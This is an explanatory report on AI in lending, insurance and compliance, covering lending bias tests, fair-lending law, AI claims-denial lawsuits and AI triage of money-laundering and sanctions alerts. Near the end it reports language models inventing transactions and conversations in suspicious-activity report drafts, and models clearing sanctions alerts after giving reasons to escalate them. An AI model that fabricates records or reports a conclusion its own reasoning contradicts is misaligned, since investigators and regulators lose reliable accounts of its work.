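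The most explicit instruction halved one gap and barely changed the others. A general request to be fair and follow the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The fourth model, Mistral, had almost no gap in refusals, but the reasons it gave differed between the original applications and the copies. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51% of the originals and 8% of the copies. An applicant can't fix or dispute "Other", so a test of decisions alone would have missed this disadvantage.

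These gaps probably overstate what a careful lender would see. The models were small, the applications had no credit scores, and the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a lender can leave out. The researchers also used a message format that the models weren't trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective.

The experiments show that an instruction that worked on one model can fail on another. A lender should therefore remove information the model doesn't need, and then test the complete system with its own prompt. Because the experiments used different models, signals and amounts of financial detail, they don't show whether newer models are fairer or whether names are just a weaker signal than neighbourhoods.

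For example, a lender could run 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name and address. Suppose the decision changes in 30 pairs, and in 22 of them the minority applicant does worse. The gap is only 1.4 percentage points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 60. The lender should investigate, and also compare the prices offered and the reasons given. It shouldn't count on credit officers to correct the bias, since the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one.

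### US lending law after the 2026 change

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group and has no adequate business justification. A lender that deliberately picks a variable to stand in for race commits disparate treatment, but when a lender's model finds such a variable on its own, the lender has more often faced claims of disparate impact.

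For almost 50 years, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) recognised both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the federal consumer-finance regulator, removed disparate impact from those rules, effective 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

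The CFPB argues that ECOA doesn't mention disparate impact or contain the language about effects that courts have relied on in other laws. Its opponents can point to the 1976 Senate report on the Act, quoted in the rule, which said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

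Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing groups filed the first in Washington in May 2026 (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lending models for this kind of disparity and so have a commercial interest in the old rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

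The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and the CFPB can't change that by rewriting the ECOA rules. The gap is therefore largest for other borrowing, such as car loans, credit cards and business loans. If the bakery were in the US, its loan for an oven would come under ECOA but not the Fair Housing Act.

States can still enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest hadn't tested its models for this. The state also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and to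 inaccurate reasons in refusal letters. The settlement required Earnest to set up governance and fair-lending tests for its AI models. The case shows what a state may pursue, but no court ruled on the allegations.

New Jersey went further in December 2025 with a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets people prove a disparity with census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory method exists. It argues that the safest response for lenders would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

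That argument is strong against a lender that sets different cut-offs for different races, but weaker against one that compares several models, none of which uses race, and picks the one that best combines accuracy with a small racial gap. Courts may not all accept this distinction, so a lender should get legal advice before it changes a model in response to a racial disparity. It should still run the tests, because state law and the Fair Housing Act may require it to defend its results, borrowers have up to five years to sue under ECOA, and a court or a later administration could restore the federal rule.

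### When insurance prices may differ

Insurers have to treat customers differently because much of their business is charging people according to risk. If the average claim costs £4,000, an insurer needs £200 a year from each driver in a group where 5% make a claim each year, and £400 from each driver in a group where 10% do. US states generally forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which traditionally means charging different prices for the same risk.

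Some price differences are unlawful even when they reflect risk. Young men have more serious car accidents than young women, but the EU's top court ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer use sex to set individual prices. European Commission guidelines let insurers keep using factors such as engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size affects risk in its own right. The same distinction applies in the postcode test for lenders.

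Other price differences are unlawful because they have nothing to do with risk. An insurer could use a model to predict which customers won't shop around and charge them more at renewal. Since 2022, the UK's FCA has banned home and motor insurers from charging existing customers more than equivalent new ones, so pricing this way can break the law even if the model's predictions are accurate.

No one can approve every car-insurance quote, so people have to check the pricing system instead. Testers can request thousands of quotes for invented customers, changing one detail at a time. They should then compare the prices with claims. Suppose customers in one area pay £500 on average and cost the insurer £325 in claims, while those in another pay £600 and cost £300. The insurer pays out 65% of premiums in the first area and only 50% in the second. Claims don't explain the higher price, so the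 insurer would have to find another good reason for it or reduce it. This comparison needs several years of data, because a few large claims can distort the figures for a small area.

Individual review makes more sense in life and commercial insurance, where an underwriter may spend an hour on one case. The underwriter should see the medical records or survey behind an AI recommendation, along with the insurer's rules, since some models in the Snorkel AI tests recommended products the insurer didn't sell.

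### Colorado, New York and the EU

Colorado's 2021 insurance law applies to outside data, such as credit or purchasing records, and the algorithms that use it. The law allows such data to be correlated with race, but using it becomes unfair if it leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for a protected group, beyond what the data's link to insurance losses and costs can reasonably justify.

Colorado's governance rules under the law have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended them to private car and health insurers in October 2025. A draft testing rule published in September 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare outcomes. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price for the same amount of cover, would trigger tests of individual variables. Those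 thresholds are a reasonable starting point for internal tests, but insurers should check whether Colorado has adopted them before treating them as law.

New York's insurance regulator set out a procedure in a July 2024 circular letter on how it interprets existing law. An insurer first checks whether its AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similar customers. If so, it needs a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. Even then, it must look for a less discriminatory variable or method and document the search. The regulator lists the approval ratio as one possible measure of the effect. It also holds insurers responsible for tools they buy from vendors.

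New York requires more than a correlation with losses. Suppose an insurer finds that a shopping-habits score predicts claims but raises prices mainly in Black neighbourhoods. The score might pass the traditional test because it predicts claims, but New York also requires the insurer to explain the link between the score and claims, and to find out whether other data, such as mileage, would predict claims as well with less effect on prices in those neighbourhoods. Most other states specify less about method. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* describes the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin as emphasising testing for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination.

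In the EU, life and health insurance pricing is on the AI Act's high-risk list. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published an opinion in August 2025 on most of the remaining uses, including car and home insurance. The opinion sets out what national supervisors should expect from insurers under existing insurance law, including fair treatment, good data, records, explanations and human oversight, all in proportion to the risk. It sets no ratio or threshold. EIOPA said it would review how supervisors are applying the opinion two years after publication, so firms may get more detailed expectations from August 2027.

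### The case for AI underwriting

The alternative to an AI system is usually a person, and human underwriters can be inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurer that gave the same realistic cases to several of its underwriters. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. This was one company, but few firms have run the same test, so most don't know how consistent their own underwriters are.

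People can also be biased. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders choose which loans to automate, so the software may not have caused either difference. Still, the larger cost gaps suggest that lenders who automate approvals should pay particular attention to prices.

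Better models may also find good borrowers whom older ones reject, such as people with steady incomes and little credit history. In 2019, the CFPB published results from Upstart, which compared its model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The figures are old and came from the company itself, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve also argued in July 2026 that AI can expand access to credit (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

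Technology doesn't guarantee this result. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* compared online lenders with banks and credit unions from 2018 to 2023, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently got worse terms than white borrowers. A model trained on past approvals may also repeat any bias in the loan officers' decisions. Massachusetts raised this concern about Earnest, which had trained its model partly on its underwriters' discretionary decisions. Training a model on whether borrowers repaid is generally safer, although the lender has no repayment data for applicants it refused.

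A firm should test its underwriters as strictly as the model before replacing them. It could give ten underwriters the same 30 files, with names and addresses varied between copies, and measure how much their decisions differ and whether any group of applicants is treated worse. If the model is more consistent, at least as accurate and no less fair on those files, keeping the decisions with people would leave customers worse off. The firm could then move its underwriters to cases where they know something the model doesn't, such as that there are roadworks outside a bakery.

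## Insurance claims

Only the insurer that sold a policy owes money on a claim, so a policyholder whose claim is refused cannot take it to another insurer the way a rejected loan applicant can apply to another lender. Insurers therefore need stricter checks on AI that refuses claims than on AI that approves them.

### From first call to payment

Suppose a pipe bursts in a kitchen and the homeowner phones the insurer. At intake, software transcribes the call, and a generative system extracts the date, the cause and the rooms affected. Many policies cover a sudden burst but exclude a gradual leak. If the caller says water "has been dripping since this morning" and the system records an "ongoing leak", the later steps in the process will rely on a wrong fact.

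The next step is the coverage check. Fixed rules can confirm that the policy was in force on the date of the burst. A language model may also find the relevant clause and suggest whether it applies. Deciding whether it applies takes interpretation, so the adjuster should see the clause and the caller's own words.

A predictive model then scores the claim for fraud. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 80 of those along with 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 575 claims, of which 495 are honest. A flag is therefore a reason to ask questions about a claim, but far too weak to justify refusing it.

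Image-recognition software may estimate the repair cost from photographs, which can't show damp under the floor. An estimate that is £2,000 too low has the same effect as refusing £2,000 of the claim, but the insurer's records will show the claim as approved.

The decision often depends on simple thresholds. The insurer might pay automatically if the policy covers the damage, the fraud score is low and the estimate is below £1,000, and send everything else to an adjuster. Before payment, software checks the bank details and looks for duplicate claims.

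### Wrong payments and wrong denials

If the insurer wrongly pays £800 for the kitchen, it loses at most that amount, but a wrong refusal may leave the homeowner without a kitchen for months. Wrongly refusing medical care can leave someone ill and untreated, and a later payment won't undo that.

An insurer can approve claims automatically without a person checking each one, but it needs to limit each payment and the daily total, search for duplicates, and audit a random sample of paid claims. It should also look for clusters of claims just below the payment limit, because fraudsters can learn what the limit is.

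Many large US employers pay their employees' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, so the employer bears the loss when a claim is wrongly paid. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers are suing UnitedHealth over alleged improper approvals and undisclosed fees, according to Emerson's *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Employer Lawsuits Heat Up Against Health Plan Administrators* reports that Kraft Heinz has also alleged that another insurer, Aetna, approved thousands of duplicate claims. An insurer that processes claims for an employer should share its audit results with that employer.

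The claims-paying agent rated earlier sends every denial to a person. This protects customers only if the insurer also counts reduced payments, early ends to care and long delays as denials. Otherwise, the system could underpay thousands of people without refusing any claims.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known dispute is about nH Predict, an AI tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. UnitedHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients.

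The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Lokken then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors, told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined those who didn't.

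UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but not deny it. It says that only naviHealth's physicians, who number about 122, can deny care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help decide when to review a patient's case.

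Even if all of that is true, the tool could affect denials. A coordinator who reviews a patient on day 14 instead of day 21 gives a physician an earlier chance to end cover. An insurer can test for this by checking whether cover tends to end close to the predicted date, and whether that changes when coordinators set review dates without seeing the prediction.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expects the ruling to encourage similar claims. Insurers should therefore check what their documents promise about who makes claims decisions.

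The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the goals of nH Predict, incentives for the staff involved and the company's internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code. It leaves for later in the case whether the tool makes coverage decisions. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth introduced naviHealth's staff and its tool together, the increase alone can't show which of them caused it.

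In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In September a *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended one deadline and required the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may be later.

### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a set of simple rules, and Cigna says it isn't AI. It checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is on a list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. If the code isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor as a proposed denial. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000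 hours at ten minutes each.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna says they have offered no facts to show an unlawful scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

The court has narrowed the case without deciding whether the reviews were adequate. Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that PxDx had not denied two plaintiffs' claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted that argument for three plaintiffs but let part of the case continue. The case was still pending in August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The dispute over which claims PxDx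 had denied is a good reason for insurers to log every system that affects a claim.

Simple rules are easier to inspect than a predictive model, since anyone can read the list of codes, but they can do as much harm. A rule denies every claim with the same combination of codes, even when the patient's medical record explains the mismatch. In 2023 the US government sued another UnitedHealth subsidiary, UMR, which processes claims for more than 2,000 employer plans. Star Tribune's *U.S. Department of Labor sues UnitedHealth Group over thousands of denied claims* reports that the government accused UMR of denying emergency-room claims solely because of their diagnosis codes. An insurer that reviews only its AI systems would miss a rule like this.

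### State Farm and extra scrutiny

The State Farm case is mainly about slow and difficult claims. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, both Black homeowners, sued the company in December 2022. Wynn's claim allegedly took months longer than a neighbour's, needed more paperwork and led to a smaller payment. The plaintiffs allege that algorithmic tools produced racial disparities in how State Farm processed claims.

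In September 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2023) dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims and allowed one under the Fair Housing Act to continue. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that the judge said they had plausibly alleged a link between State Farm's policy and the disparities. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. Nobody has yet established in court what the tools did, or whether they were AI or fixed rules. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* lists the case as ongoing, and Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* says the parties are exchanging evidence.

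An insurer can treat a customer unfairly even if it eventually pays the claim, so having a person review every denial would not be enough. The insurer should also compare waiting times, document requests and fraud referrals between groups of customers with similar claims, and check how often investigators confirm fraud in each group's referred claims. If they confirm it in 20% of referred claims from one group and 8% from another, the insurer is probably referring the second group's claims on weaker evidence.

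### What a 90% reversal rate means

Many reports say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but haven't yet proved it. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure they take from a study of a different type of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

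Even if both figures were right, they wouldn't give the tool's error rate. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 customers appeal and 18 win. Nobody has rechecked the other 9,980. If every reversal corrected a real error, between 18 and 9,998 of the denials were wrong. The table shows how very different error rates can produce the same 18 reversals.

| Wrong denials | Customers with a wrong denial who appeal | Customers with a correct denial who appeal |
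|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 18 (3.6%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| 5,000 (50%) | 18 (0.36%) | 2 (0.04%) |
| 9,000 (90%) | 18 (0.2%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The error rate is 90% only in the last row, where customers are equally likely to appeal whether the denial was right or wrong. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which makes the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But the sickest patients may have strong cases and lack the energy to appeal. McKnight's Long-Term Care News adds that patients risk having to pay for a longer stay if they lose. The number of people who don't appeal is therefore weak evidence of how many denials were correct.

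The same problem affects real figures for the whole market. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least in part, overturning about 9% of all denials. Some appeals may have succeeded because the doctor sent new evidence, so the original decision could have been reasonable.

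To find the error rate, the insurer needs to recheck a random sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. It could draw 400 of the 10,000 and mix them with approved claims, so the reviewers can't tell which were denials. The reviewers should be qualified to make the original decision and should see only the evidence available at the time. If they would have approved 40 of the 400, the error rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 13%. The insurer should then pay those 40 customers and look for others whose claims were denied because of the same errors.

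The US health department's inspector general also reviewed 250 prior-authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). The sample contained only denials, so the reviewers probably knew the original outcome, and the figure covers insurers' decisions in general, not one AI tool. The 13% figure is still a much better estimate of the error rate than the share of appeals that succeed. Insurers had reversed only about 3% of the denials in the sample (Advisory Board, 2022), so most of the wrongful denials still stood.

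### What state laws count as review

Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that when he asks insurers how they govern AI, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Cigna could have said the same about PxDx, since a doctor signed every denial. Several US states have therefore passed laws on who must decide whether care is medically necessary, and some specify what that person must consider.

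California's SB 1120, an early model in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software used in the process can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. Other states have since chosen different wording.

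| State law | In force | Main rule for denials | Could a doctor sign a batch unread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A qualified clinician considers the individual patient | No |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision "wholly or partly" | Probably not, if software proposed the denials |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny care or replace the clinician's role | Probably not |
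| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis | The AI rule alone may not prevent it |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement | No |

The last column is an interpretation, so an insurer should take legal advice on the current text. Nebraska's "sole basis" test is the weakest, because an insurer could argue that a signature is a second basis. Texas is the strictest about software, though it allows automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's rule applies to recommendations from any source, so it covers simple rules and pressure from managers as well as AI.

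None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials the reviewers catch. A doctor with automation bias could open every file, agree with every recommendation and appear to comply. An insurer that wants reviewers to catch wrong denials should also test them with seeded errors.

The laws also leave out many people. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected a patient like Lokken. Federal rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical necessity. The state laws don't cover home or car claims, so the homeowner with the burst pipe depends on the insurer's own controls and on general insurance law.

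### Insurers' arguments for automation

Insurers say that automation gets patients answers faster. MedCity News (2026) reports that in an analysis of 14 insurers, the median response to a standard prior-authorisation request took about one day in 2025. Faster answers are a benefit, but they don't justify automatic denials, because software can still approve easy requests at once under a law that requires a person to make the denials. A patient who has to get a quick denial overturned also waits longer than one whose request is carefully reviewed and approved the first time.

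Consistency is a stronger argument. The inspector general also checked insurers' refusals to pay for care already provided, and found that 18% of the refused claims met the rules. Most of those wrong refusals came from human error during manual review, so replacing software with hurried people could lead to more of them. But a system can apply a bad rule consistently, and different insurers' systems may produce different results. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers' denial rates for nursing-facility requests ranged from 0.4% to 23%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). The insurers have different patients but must all follow the same Medicare coverage rules, so a gap that wide needs an explanation.

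Insurers have good reason to screen claims for fraud, and the employers' lawsuits show that customers also complain when insurers pay too easily. Software is well suited to finding duplicates and unusual billing, but that doesn't mean it should refuse the claims it flags, since many will be honest.

After the inspector general's report, the insurers' trade group replied that Medicare Advantage plans approve most requests and that wrong denials often resulted from unclear federal guidance, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The plans did approve most requests in 2024, denying only 7.7%. But if 13% of those denials were wrong, as in the 2019 sample, the plans wrongly denied more than 500,000 requests that year.

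Mandatory physician review of all 4.1 million denials, at ten minutes each, would take about 683,000 hours a year, or roughly 380 full-time physicians across the whole Medicare Advantage market. At an assumed $150 an hour, each review would cost $25, which is trivial compared with the cost of a hospital stay or weeks of nursing care. Reviewing all 53 million requests would take about 4,900 physicians, so it makes sense to require review only for denials.

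The cost argument is stronger for small claims, such as one for a $40 blood test with the wrong code. Paying a doctor $25 to refuse the claim makes little sense, but neither does refusing it unread. The insurer could ask the clinic to correct the code, or pay the claim and audit clinics that often make the same mistake.

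## Compliance checks

In compliance checks, neither clearing nor flagging a customer is a safe default. A bank that wrongly clears a customer may move a criminal's money and break the law, while a wrong flag may leave an innocent person unable to pay the rent. By contrast, an insurer can let software approve small claims because a wrong payment costs it a limited amount.

### From alert to report

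Suppose the bakery runs a stall at a food festival and pays in £9,000 of cash over three days. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert, either because a fixed rule flags deposits far above the bakery's usual level or because a predictive model gives them a high score for being unusual.

An analyst looks at the bakery's past transactions, its line of business and any earlier alerts, and may ask the baker where the cash came from. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on anti-money-laundering (AML) work, the analyst can close the alert as harmless, keep monitoring the customer, or escalate the case for further investigation. If investigators still suspect a crime, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report (SAR) and may also restrict or close the account.

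Sanctions screening usually starts by comparing the names of customers and payees with those on an official list. When a name resembles a listed one, an analyst decides whether it belongs to the listed person. If it does, the bank must freeze the money without delay, even if the payment looks ordinary.

A bank can use AI to collect evidence on an alert, recommend an outcome, draft the report or close the alert without an analyst. Closing alerts this way needs the closest oversight, because nobody reviews a closed alert unless the bank arranges it.

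### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank processes a million transactions in a month and 1,000 of them are suspicious. The monitoring system catches 90% of those, or 900, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000, or 19,980. It raises 20,880 alerts in total, of which 4.3% are for suspicious transactions.

The system is fairly accurate, but honest transactions outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to one. Catching 99% of suspicious transactions instead of 90% would raise the share of correct alerts to only 4.7%. Halving the rate at which the system flags honest transactions would raise that share to 8.3% and almost halve the number of alerts to review.

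At 20 minutes each, the 20,880 alerts would take 6,960 hours, a month's work for about 46 people. An analyst would close 22 false alerts for every true one and might start to assume the next alert is false.

### What AI triage gains and loses

Suppose the bank adds a language model that reviews every alert first. It closes 80% of the false alerts, but also 3% of the true ones.

| Group of alerts | Alerts | Truly suspicious | Share that is right |
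|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts before triage | 20,880 | 900 | 4.3% |
| Left for analysts | 4,869 | 873 | 17.9% |
| Closed by the model | 16,011 | 27 | 0.2% |

Analysts save about 5,300 hours, and more than one in six of the cases they still review is real, which should help them stay alert. But the bank misses 27 real cases among the 16,011 that the model closed.

If a manager checks 500 closed alerts at random, there is about a 43% chance that the sample will contain none of the 27 lost cases. The bank would have to check about 1,700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in a sample of 500 would also be consistent with an error rate of up to 0.6%, or about 96 lost cases.

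The bank will find more lost cases by checking the closed alerts that are most likely to be wrong, such as those with large sums, many counterparties or a low confidence score. Suppose 1,000 such alerts contain 15 of the 27 lost cases. By checking 500 of them, the bank would find seven or eight lost cases on average, and would almost always find at least one. The checks would take about 170 hours, or 3% of the time that triage saved. The bank should still check some of the other closed alerts at random, because it may be wrong about which alerts are risky.

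Seeded errors measure the loss more directly. The bank can take past cases that led to reports, change the identifying details and run them through triage. If the model closes three of 100, the true rate is probably between 1% and 8.5%, so it could be closing between nine and 76 of the month's 900 true alerts. Some seeded cases should imitate new kinds of crime, since past reports cover only the kinds the bank already knew how to spot.

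None of these checks covers the 100 suspicious transactions that never raised an alert, almost four times as many as were lost in triage. Analysts can look for them by reviewing a sample of transactions that fell just below the alert threshold.

### How well current models investigate alerts

A model that wrongly closed only 3% of true alerts would be doing well. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports a test of 14 leading models on 79 money-laundering alerts. To pass a case, a model had to make the right escalation decision and produce an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37%.

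The models reached the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also had good enough reasoning and a good enough written record. On cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%. In 24 of the 79 cases, no model passed.

Eight of the 14 models more often missed a case that needed escalation than escalated a harmless one. For 11 of the 14, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement, not from errors in the data. Analysts who only check whether a model's facts are correct would therefore miss many of its mistakes. They also have to check whether those facts justify closing the alert.

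Bretton AI, which ran the test, sells AI services to banks. The test had only 79 cases, so the top score of 43% could plausibly reflect a true rate from 33% to 54%, and the ranking of the best models is uncertain. Randall's summary that AI "catches less than half" is misleading, because a model could correctly escalate a criminal and still fail because of a poor record. The scores are still far too low to justify letting a general-purpose model close complex alerts alone.

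Conventional machine learning may be a safer choice for the first sort. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Naser Eddin and colleagues that machine learning could cut false positives substantially while keeping most true positives.

### Sanctions screening

Huyut's own experiment used 12,200 invented customers to test three language models that a bank can run on its own computers. Of these customers, 1,200 represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, some with their names spelled as a Turkish bank might record them. The others represented people not on the lists, though some shared a listed person's name or date of birth. A written policy allowed the models to clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was really a different one.

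The models saved a lot of work. They sent between 7 and 206 innocent people to a senior investigator, compared with 298 for a simple rule that cleared customers based only on their date of birth. But the models also wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the 1,117 listed people who had raised an alert.

At first, the rule seemed to make about as many of these dangerous mistakes as the models. Huyut then found that the test data wrongly gave 21 listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the lists. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, while the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2% and so no longer met the safety standard set before the test. A bank that builds its own test should investigate every surprising result, including favorable ones.

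Each model had a different weakness. One treated small date differences, such as a swapped day and month, as proof of a different person. Another did the same with reordered or misspelled names. The third cleared some customers after giving reasons to escalate them. Huyut concludes that a bank should use these models only after a fixed date check and should escalate every case where the name is in doubt.

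The name-matching software missed even more listed people before any language model was involved. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, including 62 of the 200 whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding an AI method for comparing names cut the number missed to 61. A bank that tests only how well it handles alerts would not find these people, so it should also run listed names through the whole system in the spellings its customers use.

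The weakness with foreign names has appeared in more than one experiment. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested the matching of records from 293 datasets in 45 jurisdictions. According to Huyut, the language models beat a rule-based matcher, but their errors were concentrated in names written in different scripts and in small discrepancies such as dates one day apart. People who share a common name with someone on a list also face repeated false alerts. A bank should compare how often it stops payments, and how long it takes to release them, for customers with names from different languages.

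### Identity checks

When a customer opens an account online, software may check that a passport is genuine and that the photograph matches the applicant's face. The FSB describes a digital bank that also compares each applicant's face with those of its other customers and looks for suspicious backgrounds in the pictures, which can reveal one person controlling several accounts. The comparison takes seconds, but the FSB gives no error rates.

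Searching a whole database for a face is much more likely to produce a false match than checking one face against one passport. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. At a bank with a million customers, a new applicant would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. Matching image backgrounds can also mislead, for example when students in the same hall of residence open accounts. A match should lead to another check, such as a video call or a branch visit, before the bank refuses anyone.

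*KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) reports that an analyst at a medium-sized financial technology company spends 30 to 90 minutes checking each business customer, and that the slowest part is searching the web for signs of fraud or other trouble. AI can do the search, but it may find a fraud case about a different company with a similar name. The analyst therefore needs to see the article and a detail that ties it to the customer, such as an address or a company number.

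### Drafting suspicious-activity reports

A suspicious activity report (SAR) includes a narrative that explains who did what, when, where and how. US banks normally have 30 days to file after they detect the activity, or up to 60 if they can't identify a suspect. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes.

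Naik and colleagues gave case data directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple cases but invented transactions and conversations in complex ones, even when told not to add anything. Correcting those drafts took as much time as the AI had saved. These models are several generations old, but Randall's figures suggest that documentation is still a weak point.

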